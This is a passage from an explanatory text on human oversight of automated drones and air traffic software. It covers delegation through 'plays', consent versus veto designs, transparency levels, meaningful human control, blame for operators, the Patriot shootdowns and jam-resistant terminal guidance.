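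The wording of the message matters as much as its timing. The message shows that the best solution would take SAS123 1.7 nautical miles closer to the border than the rule allows, and that the software has found no conflicting traffic on the other side. The controller only has to decide whether the exception is worth requesting. If the message instead offered a choice between turning SAS123 left or right, the controller would have to study the traffic before answering.

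**Getting a response.** The controller reads the message, calls the neighbouring controller if the idea seems reasonable, and answers yes or no.

If the answer is yes, the software turns SAS123 right. If the answer is no, if no answer comes, or if there is no good moment to ask, it turns SAS123 left.

A missed question therefore adds a few miles to the flight but does not endanger anyone. In a handover, by contrast, the aircraft may have nobody in effective control until the operator responds. The question also leaves the controller a real decision, because the controller can weigh a rule against efficiency and may have information that the software lacks.

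But Nylin and colleagues intend the design only for non-critical situations and leave emergencies to alarms and backup systems, so it would not have helped the pilot at Nogales. They also say that controllers would not need to monitor the software, which assumes that the software can detect when it has reached its limits. The design also leaves open Bainbridge's question of who notices when an alarm fails. And a busy controller would receive fewer questions, so the software would make more decisions when traffic was most demanding.

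The evidence is still limited. Nylin and colleagues examined this one situation in an air traffic simulator. The automated system did not exist, so they scripted the aircraft to fly as if it had given the instructions and used the playback to study the timing. They did not measure whether controllers made better decisions or felt less stress.

Swedish controllers were willing to let a digital assistant coordinate a flight near a sector border. The assistant used a variant of this design, but Lundberg and colleagues report that the controllers found its message too detailed because the traffic it described was in someone else's sector. This gives some support to fitting the question to the person's job.

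### Landing or holding without a handover

A designer could also have the software land the drone or hold its position when it reaches a limit, instead of ever handing control back. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and inexpensive to stop, but noted that an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised first. Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response. Bainbridge argued that nobody should build a system if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

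A small multirotor can often hover or land where it is, while a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving. The Predator B at Nogales could not land by itself. If its link had never returned, it would have kept flying its programmed route until it ran out of fuel and crashed.

People still make decisions in such a system, but they make them before the flight and may make them badly. A contractor had chosen the points on the Predator's lost-link route using a satellite-image website, where some pictures were one to three years old. Neither the contractor nor Customs and Border Protection used any other method to check that the points were away from populated areas. The NTSB also found that pilots did not know what path the drone would take at first, which left them poorly prepared to use their authority to change the route.

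If the delivery drone always landed as soon as its software reached a limit, it might come down in a road, and an operator who could see a lorry coming would be unable to stop the landing. The drone might also land because its software could not identify a harmless shadow in the garden, and the customer would go without medicine that the operator could have delivered safely.

Holding position gives the operator more say in what happens next. If the battery allows four minutes of hovering, the operator has that long to look at the video and choose a landing place, and the drone can land by itself if the operator doesn't respond. This is still a kind of handover, but a much slower one. It works only if the drone can hold safely, which it can't do if a motor is failing or an error in its position estimate is making it drift towards a wall.

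The two accidents show why neither answer suits every failure. At Kanoya, the lost-link software was handling the problem it was built for, and leaving it in charge would probably have saved the drone. At Nogales, the software could follow a route but could not turn the fuel back on, which a person with a working console and a clear warning could have done.

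## Designs for delegating, taking back and understanding control

At Kanoya, the crew watched their drone take off again without realising that the lost-link software was flying it. Such confusion is less likely when the operator has delegated the task to the software, because the operator then knows what the drone is supposed to be doing. In delegation, the operator gives the software a task and some authority to make decisions within it, but stays responsible for the result.

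### Calling a play

The best-known design for delegating to drones borrows from American football, where a team's playbook contains named plans, or plays. When the captain calls a play, every player knows the aim and roughly what to do, and works out the details on the field. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman applied this idea to planning missions for unmanned aircraft. The operator calls a play by name, adds whatever instructions seem important, and leaves the rest to planning software. The operator and the software work from the same list of tasks and subtasks, so the operator can delegate a whole mission or one part of it.

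Christopher Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction in *Delegation Architectures*. The table applies them to a search for a missing walker.

| Instruction | Example | What the software must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Find the walker | Reach it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | Search the valley in parallel strips | Follow the plan, or report that it can't |
| Something to avoid | Keep out of the rescue helicopter's approach path | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
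| Something to include | Search the footpath first | Include it, or report that it can't |
| Priorities | Finishing before dark matters more than saving battery | Prefer options that score well on them |

Miller's prototype for combat drones let operators choose a plan and specify what it should include. An operator who chose an attack on an airfield had to give a target, a home base, a staging point and a meeting point. The software could then work out the rest, so as few as five selections produced a plan for several aircraft. Operators who wanted more control could also specify formations or take-off heights.

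### One search from call to execution

Suppose the operator has four drones and two hours of daylight. The operator calls the search play, draws an area of 6 square kilometres on the map, and adds the instructions about the helicopter and the footpath.

Each drone can fly for 30 minutes and needs three minutes to reach the valley and three to return, which leaves 24 minutes for searching. At 10 metres per second, with a camera that covers a strip 100 metres wide, it can search 1.44 square kilometres in that time. Even if turning takes no time, four drones can search only 5.76 square kilometres, so the software reports that the area is slightly too large.

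The operator could send the drones higher, where each camera covers a wider strip but a person looks smaller. A second flight with fresh batteries would cover everything but would take longer. The operator instead leaves out a lake of 0.3 square kilometres, and the plan now fits. The software divides the area into strips and assigns them to drones. The operator checks the plan on the map and starts it.

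Twelve minutes into the search, one drone's camera picks up a warm shape. Under the play, that drone circles and sends pictures while the others keep searching. The operator sees a person lying beside a wall and keeps the drone overhead to guide the rescue team.

| Level of control | Operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | Treats the report as a search | |
| 5. Effects | Wants the walker found before dark | |
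| 4. Values | Gives up the lake to finish in one flight | Reports that the area is too large |
| 3. Generic plans | Picks the search play | Offers a library of plays |
| 2. Implementation | Draws the area and puts the footpath first | Divides the strips among the drones |
| 1. Physical action | | Flies the drones |

The operator took back one drone without having to fly it by hand. But this left about half of that drone's share unsearched, and the others had almost no battery to spare. If the person by the wall turned out to be someone else, about 0.7 square kilometres would still need searching. The software can calculate that area, but the operator has to decide whether to release the drone or send another one out later.

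Calling a play also lets operators adjust their instructions to the time available. An operator can send every drone home if there are only ten seconds, or specify the order of the strips if there are ten minutes.

### What a play leaves unsaid

An order that covered every possibility would be a computer program and would take as long to write, so some rules have to apply without being stated in each order. In *Trust and Delegation* (2014), Miller gives the example of drones that return to a set point when they lose their link, whatever play they are carrying out. People can use common sense to fill gaps in the orders they are given, but software has only the rules written for it.

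These rules can surprise the operator. If the drone circling over the walker is programmed to go home at 20% battery, it will leave even if the rescue team is two minutes away. Miller recommends that the software warn the operator before a play starts if the play will take a drone to its fuel limit, so that the operator can send a replacement in time.

A library of plays also limits what operators can ask for. Miller's prototype was meant to eventually let users define new plays, but nobody had built that feature. Sam, the fictional controller in the Swedish study, faced the same limit with her geofences.

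A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could loosen this limit by turning ordinary sentences into plays. But these are often ambiguous. "Check the river again and stay low" could mean 20 metres above the water or just below the cloud. Before any drone moves, the interface should therefore show the operator the route and height it has derived from the sentence. In an emergency, a button marked "all home" would be quicker than a sentence and would always mean the same thing.

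The early evidence for plays comes from *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They used plays, directed robots from point to point, or did both. The three experiments gave initial support to flexible delegation, but the game has few of the background rules that could surprise a drone operator.

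### Adjustable and adaptive automation

Plays are a form of adjustable automation, which Miller and Parasuraman call "adaptable", because the operator decides how much to delegate. Adaptive automation changes the division of work on its own when it detects conditions such as overload. For example, if an operator with five drones stopped answering messages, adaptive software might start choosing detours without the operator's approval.

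The operator of an adjustable system can decide how work is divided but needs time to do so. Some of the missile planners in Boussemart and colleagues' study did not find that time under pressure. An adaptive system would help such people, but it gives much of the authority to whoever defines overload. Its operators may also lose a task they wanted to keep, or not know whether they or the system is doing it.

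Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser tested adaptive help in 2009. Participants supervised several simulated air and ground vehicles while the software measured how well they noticed changes on the display. If a participant's score fell below a threshold, the software began recognising targets automatically. Participants noticed more changes and had a lower workload than without this help. The improvement was larger than with automatic target recognition that did not depend on their scores.

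The timing of the help therefore mattered, at least when the software measured the right thing. But a bad measure can do harm, as in the faulty assistance that Uzun and Yildiz studied. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, by Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, presents a simulator for studying such adjustments. The paper lists fatigue, trust, task complexity and differences in how people and machines understand the task among the factors that may matter. Most of these are harder to measure than missed changes on a screen.

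As a compromise, the software can detect overload and offer help, which the operator can accept or refuse. The designer then has to decide what happens if an overloaded operator doesn't answer.

### Consent and veto with four drones

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of sharing a decision. The analysis covered 41 people, who each tried all four designs. More than half had never flown a drone. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves and photographed possible targets. Each target had to be labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, and at the end of the five-minute mission the participant chose a safe route for a convoy.

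| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software | Finds the target | Also suggests a label | Also fills in the label | Also confirms the label |
| The participant | Chooses and confirms a label | Chooses and confirms a label | Confirms or changes the label | Can change the label afterwards |
| Correct targets | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload | 61 | 61 | 54 | 53 |
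| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong routes | 4 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 1 of 41 | 2 of 41 |

"Veto" here means step 7 of the ten-step scale. The timed veto of step 6 might give different results.

Consent and veto both led to better accuracy, lower workload and less distress than manual work or advice. Advice did not measurably reduce participants' effort, probably because they had to read the software's suggestion and still look at each picture and pick a label.

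Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these three measures. But participants left more wrong labels uncorrected with veto, and one complained of "not having any control and just reviewing". Rebensky and colleagues prefer consent for this reason, and because fewer people chose the wrong route with it, though the difference was only one person.

It is also unclear how much the participants' consent improved accuracy. In each mission the software missed two targets and mislabelled two, so by itself it would have got about 83 to 85% right. With consent, the combined score was 89%. If both figures measure success in the same way, participants fixed, on net, slightly more than one of the four mistakes. They had little time to do better, because a new target appeared about every 12 seconds on average. If eight drones had each found targets at the same rate, participants would have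 had six seconds per target and might have started clicking "confirm" out of habit.

The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of photographs taken by hand were far from average. These may have been the people who trusted the software most or least, so the results may understate how much operators' reactions vary.

### NASA's wildfire assistant

Plays work only if the operator notices that one is needed. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues gave ten certified drone pilots three plays. One sent drones home, another landed them at a chosen site, and the third gave one drone's remaining route to another. The pilots could apply a play to one, several or all of the drones.

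Each pilot supervised four simulated drones mapping a fire, in four trials of about 15 minutes. In two trials, one drone's battery drained unusually fast, and in the other two, the weather closed in on all four drones. The pilots faced each problem once alone and once with an assistant, which showed a risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended a play when the score reached 50. Pilots could type "why" to get the reason.

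| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who used a play for the battery problem | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pilots who used a play for the weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to the first play in bad weather | 66.8 s | 33.5 s |

The averages for the weather problem exclude the five pilots who never acted without the assistant, so the real difference was larger. Commands to a whole team were also useful in this problem, because one play brought all four drones home. But a team command gives every drone the same instruction, which is a drawback if one of them is circling over a missing person.

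The pilots' ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust hardly changed with the assistant. Situation awareness averaged 27.4 out of a possible 46 without it and 27.3 with it, even though most pilots working alone had missed the failing battery. People rating their own awareness can't account for a problem they never noticed, so such ratings are a poor guide to whether an assistant helps.

Nine of the ten pilots followed the assistant's recommendation both times. The tenth acted before the recommendation appeared. Only half previewed a play before starting it. The researchers had scripted the warnings, so none of the recommendations were bad, and the experiment can't show whether the pilots were judging the advice or simply obeying it. It does show that a timely warning can let operators make a decision they would otherwise have missed.

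### Medical deliveries in New York State

Most of these experiments took place in simulators, but *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) describes 19 real flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test sites in upstate New York. The pilot could see the drone on 16 of the flights. The other three went beyond the pilot's sight, and the researchers classed these as high-autonomy flights.

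Observers gave the pilots the highest rating for situation awareness on all three long-distance flights, and slightly lower ratings on average on the other flights. But only two pilots took part, both experienced and in their early forties. The researchers calculated that the study had a 19 to 61% chance of detecting a real difference in pilots' performance, so the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that there was none.

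The drone's measured deviation from its route was 71% lower on the long-distance flights, but this may mostly reflect the shape of the routes. The researchers measured deviation by how much the drone's direction varied, and the long-distance flights went in straight lines while the others went in large loops. Field studies like this are needed, but this one can't show how much autonomy suits a delivery pilot.

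### Three levels of explanation

Operators who delegate also need enough information to know when to step in. Transparency is the extent to which an automated system shows its goals, reasons, limits and expected results. A widely used model by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divides transparency into three levels, which correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. The table applies these levels to a delivery drone's detour.

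| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic information | The drone is taking the river route |
| 2 | Reasons | The police have closed the direct route, and the river route passes over fewest people |
| 3 | Expected outcome | It will arrive six minutes late with 15% battery |

Zou and Borst (2026) point out in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* that this may be too little when automation fails. An operator may then need to know how the software reached its answer, which the three levels do not explicitly cover.

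Another approach is to show what is possible with a solution-space display, which marks the limits on any solution, whoever proposes it. The coloured headings on detect-and-avoid displays work like this. For route planning, Zou and Borst draw the area that a drone can still use on its remaining battery.

Suppose a drone is 4 kilometres from its destination and has enough battery for 6. It can pass through any point as long as the distance to that point plus the distance from there to the destination is no more than 6 kilometres. These points form an ellipse with the drone at one focus and the destination at the other. Halfway along, the drone can be up to √(3² − 2²), or about 2.2 kilometres, to either side of the direct line. (Wind would change the shape.)

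When the map shows the ellipse and the closed airspace, an operator can spot a detour beyond the three the software offers and ask for it, instead of only accepting or refusing those three.

Transparency does not necessarily make people accept advice more often. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) summarises the MAHALO project, in which 36 air traffic controllers received advice on keeping aircraft apart. Some saw only the recommended course, some also saw a solution-space diagram, and some saw the diagram with a written explanation. Transparency had no overall effect on their responses, but controllers responded better when the advice matched the separation distance they usually preferred.

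Advice modelled on a controller's habits may be easier to check because it resembles the controller's own plan. But the software may also copy the controller's mistakes, and a high acceptance rate would hide them. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that developers still test how well such advice performs, and that the software explain why when it departs from the controller's usual approach.

### What controllers and drone experts want to see

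Zou and Borst sort information about an automated route planner into three groups. Operational transparency covers the planned route, its purpose and its expected results. Domain transparency covers the limits on the flight, such as battery, wind and no-fly zones. Engineering transparency covers how the software works, including which routes it explored, how it scored them and how the search proceeded.

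Suppose the software reports that it can't find a route for the drone around an approaching aircraft. The operational information shows where and when the two would come too close. The domain information shows a gap between two closed areas that the drone has enough battery to reach. The engineering information shows that the software divides the map into squares too large to fit through the gap. The operator then knows that the drone is not trapped and can look for a way to guide it through.

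Zou and Borst asked 12 air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts to rate how useful 20 pieces of information would be in a simple conflict, a complex one and a software failure. Both groups found operational information clearly more useful than engineering information. One controller wanted to know why the software chose a route and what its disadvantages were, but not how it had found the route. Interest in how the software worked rose when it failed and fell when the traffic became complex.

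The survey respondents gave these opinions about pictures and written scenarios, without having to manage traffic. Operators want the most information when the software has failed, which may be when they have the least time to look at it. Zou and Borst suggest showing details on demand and training people to find the relevant ones quickly.

More than half of the controllers, and more than half of the drone experts, would rather control drones directly than rely on geofences or adjust the software's route. When the traffic became complex, controllers favoured geofences more and drone experts favoured direct control more. Each group seems to have preferred what its members had learned in their jobs, so a single interface for taking back control may not suit both.

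### Controllers who preferred a bare answer

The ARTIMATION project tested how much explanation controllers want with a proposed solution. Its software resolved conflicts between aircraft by generating many sets of routes and gradually improving the best ones. In *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022) displayed the result in three ways. The simplest display showed only the new routes and the orders needed to carry them out. A heat map added green areas where aircraft could safely go and red areas where they would conflict. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, sometimes with an alternative, and indicated how long the controller could wait before acting.

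Eight of nine experienced controllers preferred the bare solution. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, reports the same preference from all 11 experts in the full study. The two papers give the same average ratings, so the nine controllers were probably among the 11. Of ten students, six preferred the bare solution, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

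The experts' main reason was lack of time. One said controllers have about a second to understand a tool's proposal. They also worried about clutter and about losing track of other aircraft while they read. They thought explanations belonged in training and debriefings, or on the screen when a controller asks for them.

But the experiment did not put the experts under that pressure. They watched a conflict develop for 45 seconds and then had to look at the proposed solution for at least 30 seconds, so their preference was partly a prediction about their real work. The researchers did not find that the bare display led to better decisions, and the experts rated it slightly less trustworthy than the other two, though the difference was not significant.

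Experience may explain part of the preference. Experts tended to compare the software's solution with their own, while students were more open to solutions they had not thought of. People who already have an answer can judge a bare proposal quickly, but those who don't may have no other answer to compare it with. This fits the alien-medicine experiment, in which giving their own answer first made people under time pressure less likely to copy bad advice.

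*Delegation and transparency* (Miller, 2014) offers a way to reduce the conflict between explanation and speed. Delegating would save operators no effort if they had to follow everything the software did, so what it shows them should depend on what they delegated. Miller's example is a senior anaesthetist who supervises several colleagues by reviewing their plans at the start, hearing occasional updates, and accepting interruptions when something departs from the plan.

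In the search for the walker, the operator would study the plan before take-off. During the flight, the screen would alert the operator only if a drone fell behind, found something or was about to break off. The explanation could be short because the operator would already know the plan. This depends on the software detecting the departure from the plan, which it may not do if its position estimate is wrong.

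### Design principles and their evidence

Researchers have tested some of the principles below better than others. "Preference" means that people said they wanted something, but researchers did not test whether it improved their decisions.

| Principle | Evidence | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| Let operators combine ready-made plays with detailed orders | The 2005 robot game gave initial support | Experiment, in a game |
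| Warn operators about slowly developing problems and offer a play | All ten of Dulchinos and colleagues' pilots acted on the battery problem with a warning, against two without | Small experiment with scripted warnings |
| Remove a step from the work when adding advice | In Rebensky and colleagues' study, filling in the label lowered workload and merely suggesting it did not | Experiment, mostly with inexperienced people |
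| Ask for consent before actions that are hard to undo | Rebensky and colleagues' participants left more wrong labels uncorrected with veto, but overall accuracy was about the same | Experiment, with a weak result |
| Add help when an operator's performance falls | The 2009 experiment on supervising several vehicles | Experiment, in a simulator |
| Show the route, its results and its limits first, and the software's workings on request | Zou and Borst's survey | Preference |
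| Explain the software in training and planning, and keep urgent proposals short | Hurter and colleagues' 11 experts | Preference |
| Show before the start which background rules could interrupt a play | Miller's fuel-limit example | **Argument alone** |
| During a flight, report departures from the agreed plan | Miller's comparison with anaesthetists | **Argument alone** |
| Let operators see and change the threshold at which adaptive software steps in | The threshold decides who does the work | **Argument alone** |
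| Show how the software has interpreted a spoken or typed order before the drones act | Ordinary sentences can be ambiguous | **Argument alone** |

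## When an operator's control is more than formal

A clear display and a cancel button give an operator formal control over a drone. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have proposed several tests of whether this control is more than formal, and a single case shows how the tests differ.

Suppose a police helicopter blocks a delivery drone's route. The planning software picks a detour over a school sports field, and the drone will take it in ten seconds unless the operator presses "cancel". The software uses census data, which show that few people live there. The operator drove past the school this morning and knows it is holding a sports day.

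To use the veto, the operator has to notice the message, recognise that the detour is bad, and press the button in time. Suppose, for illustration, that operators notice 90% of such messages, recognise 80% of the bad detours they notice, and press the button within the ten-second window in 60% of those cases. The veto then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%, of bad detours. If a thirty-second window raised the 60% to 95%, the veto would stop 68%. A company could measure the real rates in a simulator, but it would still have to decide whether the veto stopped enough bad detours and who should be responsible for the others.

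### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered arms-control debates around 2013, when campaigners used it to object to weapons that choose their own targets. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people can be morally responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise, as long as the action came from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

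Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for control that is more than formal. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one of those people must understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

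The company doesn't want its drones to fly over crowds, but its software responds only to where people live, which doesn't show where crowds gather on a sports day. The operator knows about the sports day, so the operator and the software together could meet the tracking condition, but only if ten seconds is long enough for the operator to use the veto. Giving the software a feed of public events would also meet the condition in this case, without any veto. The ability to intervene is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control.

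Tracing is harder to satisfy than it looks because the same person must both understand the system and feel responsible for its use. An operator may feel responsible for the flight without knowing how the software scores routes, while an engineer who knows how it scores them may never think about sports days. They don't meet the condition individually or jointly. A safety manager who set the ten-second limit after watching operators use it in a simulator might qualify.

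It is hard to decide whose reasons should count. The customer wants the medicine quickly, the company wants few cancellations, and the parents want no drones overhead. In *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020), Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sort reasons by how close they are to the action, from a driver's intention to turn, through plans, to values that a whole society may hold. The order resembles the six levels of cognitive control. It can help show where people disagree, but someone still has to settle the disagreement.

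A company could also try to satisfy the tracing condition merely by naming a responsible person. To guard against this, *Meaningful Human Control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2022) calls for people's responsibility to match both their authority and their ability to control the system. The operator in the example always has the authority to cancel, but can stop a bad detour only 43% of the time.

### Authentic values and real options

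Carina Prunkl's *Human Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is about the person rather than the system. Prunkl divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that people's beliefs, values and reasons are their own and do not come from manipulation or similar influences. Agency means that people have meaningful options and can act on those values. (The Swedish definition, freedom to reason and choose, touches on both.)

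The operator's worry about the children is authentic, but with too little time the operator can't act on it. More time would help only if cancelling had an acceptable outcome. If cancelling left the drone heading for the helicopter, the operator might reasonably let the drone fly over the children. A button that made the drone hover could then give the operator more agency than another twenty seconds would.

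Authenticity can fail even when there is plenty of time. Suppose the company counts every cancellation against the operator, and for months the software has labelled the route it recommends "safe", meaning only that the battery will last. After a while the operator may stop wanting to cancel anything. Training and incentives shape everyone's working habits, so it is hard to say when this becomes a loss of autonomy. The philosopher John Christman has suggested asking whether people would still accept a preference as their own after reflecting on how they came to have it. An operator who learned what "safe" meant might no longer accept the reluctance to cancel as their own.

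The table shows how the results change with small changes to the veto.

| Version of the case | Tracking | Tracing | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator needs twelve seconds, and nobody has checked | Fails, because the fact about the crowd can't affect the route | Fails | Fails |
| The operator needs twelve seconds, but the software has a list of public events | Passes for listed events | Passes if a manager knows the list's gaps and takes responsibility for them | Fails |
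| The operator needs five seconds but can choose only the crowd or the helicopter | Partly passes | Depends on what the operator understands | Mostly fails |
| The operator needs five seconds and can make the drone hover | Passes | Depends on what the operator understands | Passes |

In the second version, the children are protected but the operator decides nothing. That may satisfy someone who cares mainly about outcomes, but anyone concerned with the operator's autonomy would have to ask whether the operator had any say over the list or the rule that uses it.

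### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for people blamed for events they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

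One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed on the operators. A light on their panel had led them to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve.

A ten-second veto could easily produce a moral crumple zone. If the drone fell on the sports field, the company's log might show that the detour appeared at 14:02:10 and that nobody had cancelled it by 14:02:20. This would look like agreement, though the operator might still have been reading the message or busy with another drone. The operator could then be blamed, much as the investigator at Kanoya blamed the crew but not the design. A fairer log would also record when the operator first looked at the message and what else needed attention then.

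Operators do sometimes deserve blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and weak risk assessment as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver could have watched the road at any given moment and failed to, but Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly for long periods. Elish's term is a useful warning about how people assign blame, but it is not a way to measure how much the driver deserved.

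### What intentional binding measures

The sense of agency is the feeling of being in control. Psychologists often measure it through intentional binding, which is the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are.

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras demonstrated the effect in *Voluntary Actions and Conscious Awareness* (2002). Participants pressed a key, heard a tone 250 milliseconds later, and used a fast-moving clock hand to report when each event happened. Compared with reports of a key press or tone on its own, the press seemed 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier. The gap therefore seemed to last 250 − 15 − 46 = 189 milliseconds. When the researchers made the finger twitch by magnetically stimulating the brain, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart instead.

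Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues applied this to flying in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). Participants supervised a simulated aircraft that sometimes had to avoid another one, at four levels of automation. At the lowest, the participant worked out the manoeuvre and entered it. At the highest, the software did everything and the participant watched. After the command, a signal reported the result, and the participant estimated the delay between the two. As automation increased, participants judged the delay to be longer, which means weaker binding, and rated their own control lower.

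In a later experiment from the same group, *Agency Modulates Interactions with Automation Technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018), participants felt more in control and accepted the automation more readily when the software announced what it was about to do. The countdown on a veto also announces what the software is about to do, so it could make the operator feel more in control of the detour even if ten seconds were too short to stop it.

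Researchers disagree about whether binding depends on intention. Marc Buehner, in *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012), found binding when a machine pressed the key, and argued that people perceive causes and effects as closer together in time regardless of who or what acts. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki, Lush and colleagues found about as much binding when participants watched a virtual hand press a button as when they pressed it themselves.

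If Buehner is right, Berberian and colleagues' participants may have judged the delay to be longer because the link between command and result was less clear to them, not because the command felt less like their own. Their ratings of control changed in the same direction, which is some reassurance. But Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, found no correlation between binding and people's own reports. Binding might help a company notice that its operators are disengaging. To find out whether they can stop a bad detour, the company has to give them bad detours and count how many they stop.

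### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

An operator can't undo a strike the way a drone can often turn back from a bad detour, so armed forces have had to write down what role a person should have. The best-known American wording is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

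The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. A drone that fires after ten seconds unless someone presses "cancel" is therefore autonomous, while one that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. The line between the two falls roughly between steps 5 and 6 of the ten-step scale. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks.

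The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon. It added that people can exercise this judgment without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

On this reading, a ten-second veto could be acceptable if a commander had already restricted the drone to, say, radar vehicles in a small area for twenty minutes. This is sensible, because such limits often matter more than the operator's final decision. But the directive gives no minimum time for a veto, so an operator who thought ten seconds too short would have to argue from the circumstances, probably with the people who had approved the system.

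### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, perhaps because its equipment had lost power. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in what they thought was self-defence.

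The crew had six times as long as the operator in the example, but little that could have changed their minds. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit the Tornado's flight path. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats, not false alarms. Much of their communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the air traffic. Another minute spent looking at the same symbol probably would not have helped, but it might have if someone had used it to contact a unit that knew about the Tornado.

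A second accident, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first version of the directive, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot network showed what looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to a ready state. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone making a separate decision to shoot.

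In 2005, the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system ran largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but the batteries faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

Both shootdowns fail the tracking condition because the system did not respond to the fact that the aircraft were friendly, which everyone cared about. A veto would have helped only if the person holding it could have learned that fact.

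### Drones that finish an attack after jamming

An operator can also lose the veto partway through an attack. In Ukraine, both sides fly small explosive drones by video and jam each other's radio links. A drone often loses its link on the final approach, when it is low and close to the jammer. Developers have responded with terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a target in the video and software on the drone follows that patch of the image and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

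Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation has raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. This gives militaries a strong reason to use it, although wartime estimates like these are hard to check.

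Suppose the link fails when the drone is 500 metres from a parked lorry and flying at 25 metres per second, so that it will arrive in 20 seconds. The operator has twice as long as in the ten-second case but can no longer change the drone's course. If a family walks up to the lorry after five seconds, or its driver raises his hands, the drone won't turn away unless its software can recognise what has happened. The tracker might also switch from the lorry to a similar vehicle next to it.

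A person still chose this target, so the US directive would treat the drone as semi-autonomous. The 2012 version also required that such weapons on unmanned aircraft not select new targets if they lost contact with the operator. A drone that lost its link and then searched for another target would not fit that category, because nobody would have chosen what it attacked.

With terminal guidance, the operator makes the last real decision when marking the target. An operator who knows that the link may fail can wait for a clearer view or pick a target with nobody nearby. The designer could also let the operator choose beforehand what the drone does if the link fails, such as continuing, turning away or crashing in an empty field. This is the military equivalent of the delivery drone's lost-link procedure, and in both cases the choice gives the operator much less control if they don't know which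 setting is active.

### Machine speed and a decision on each target

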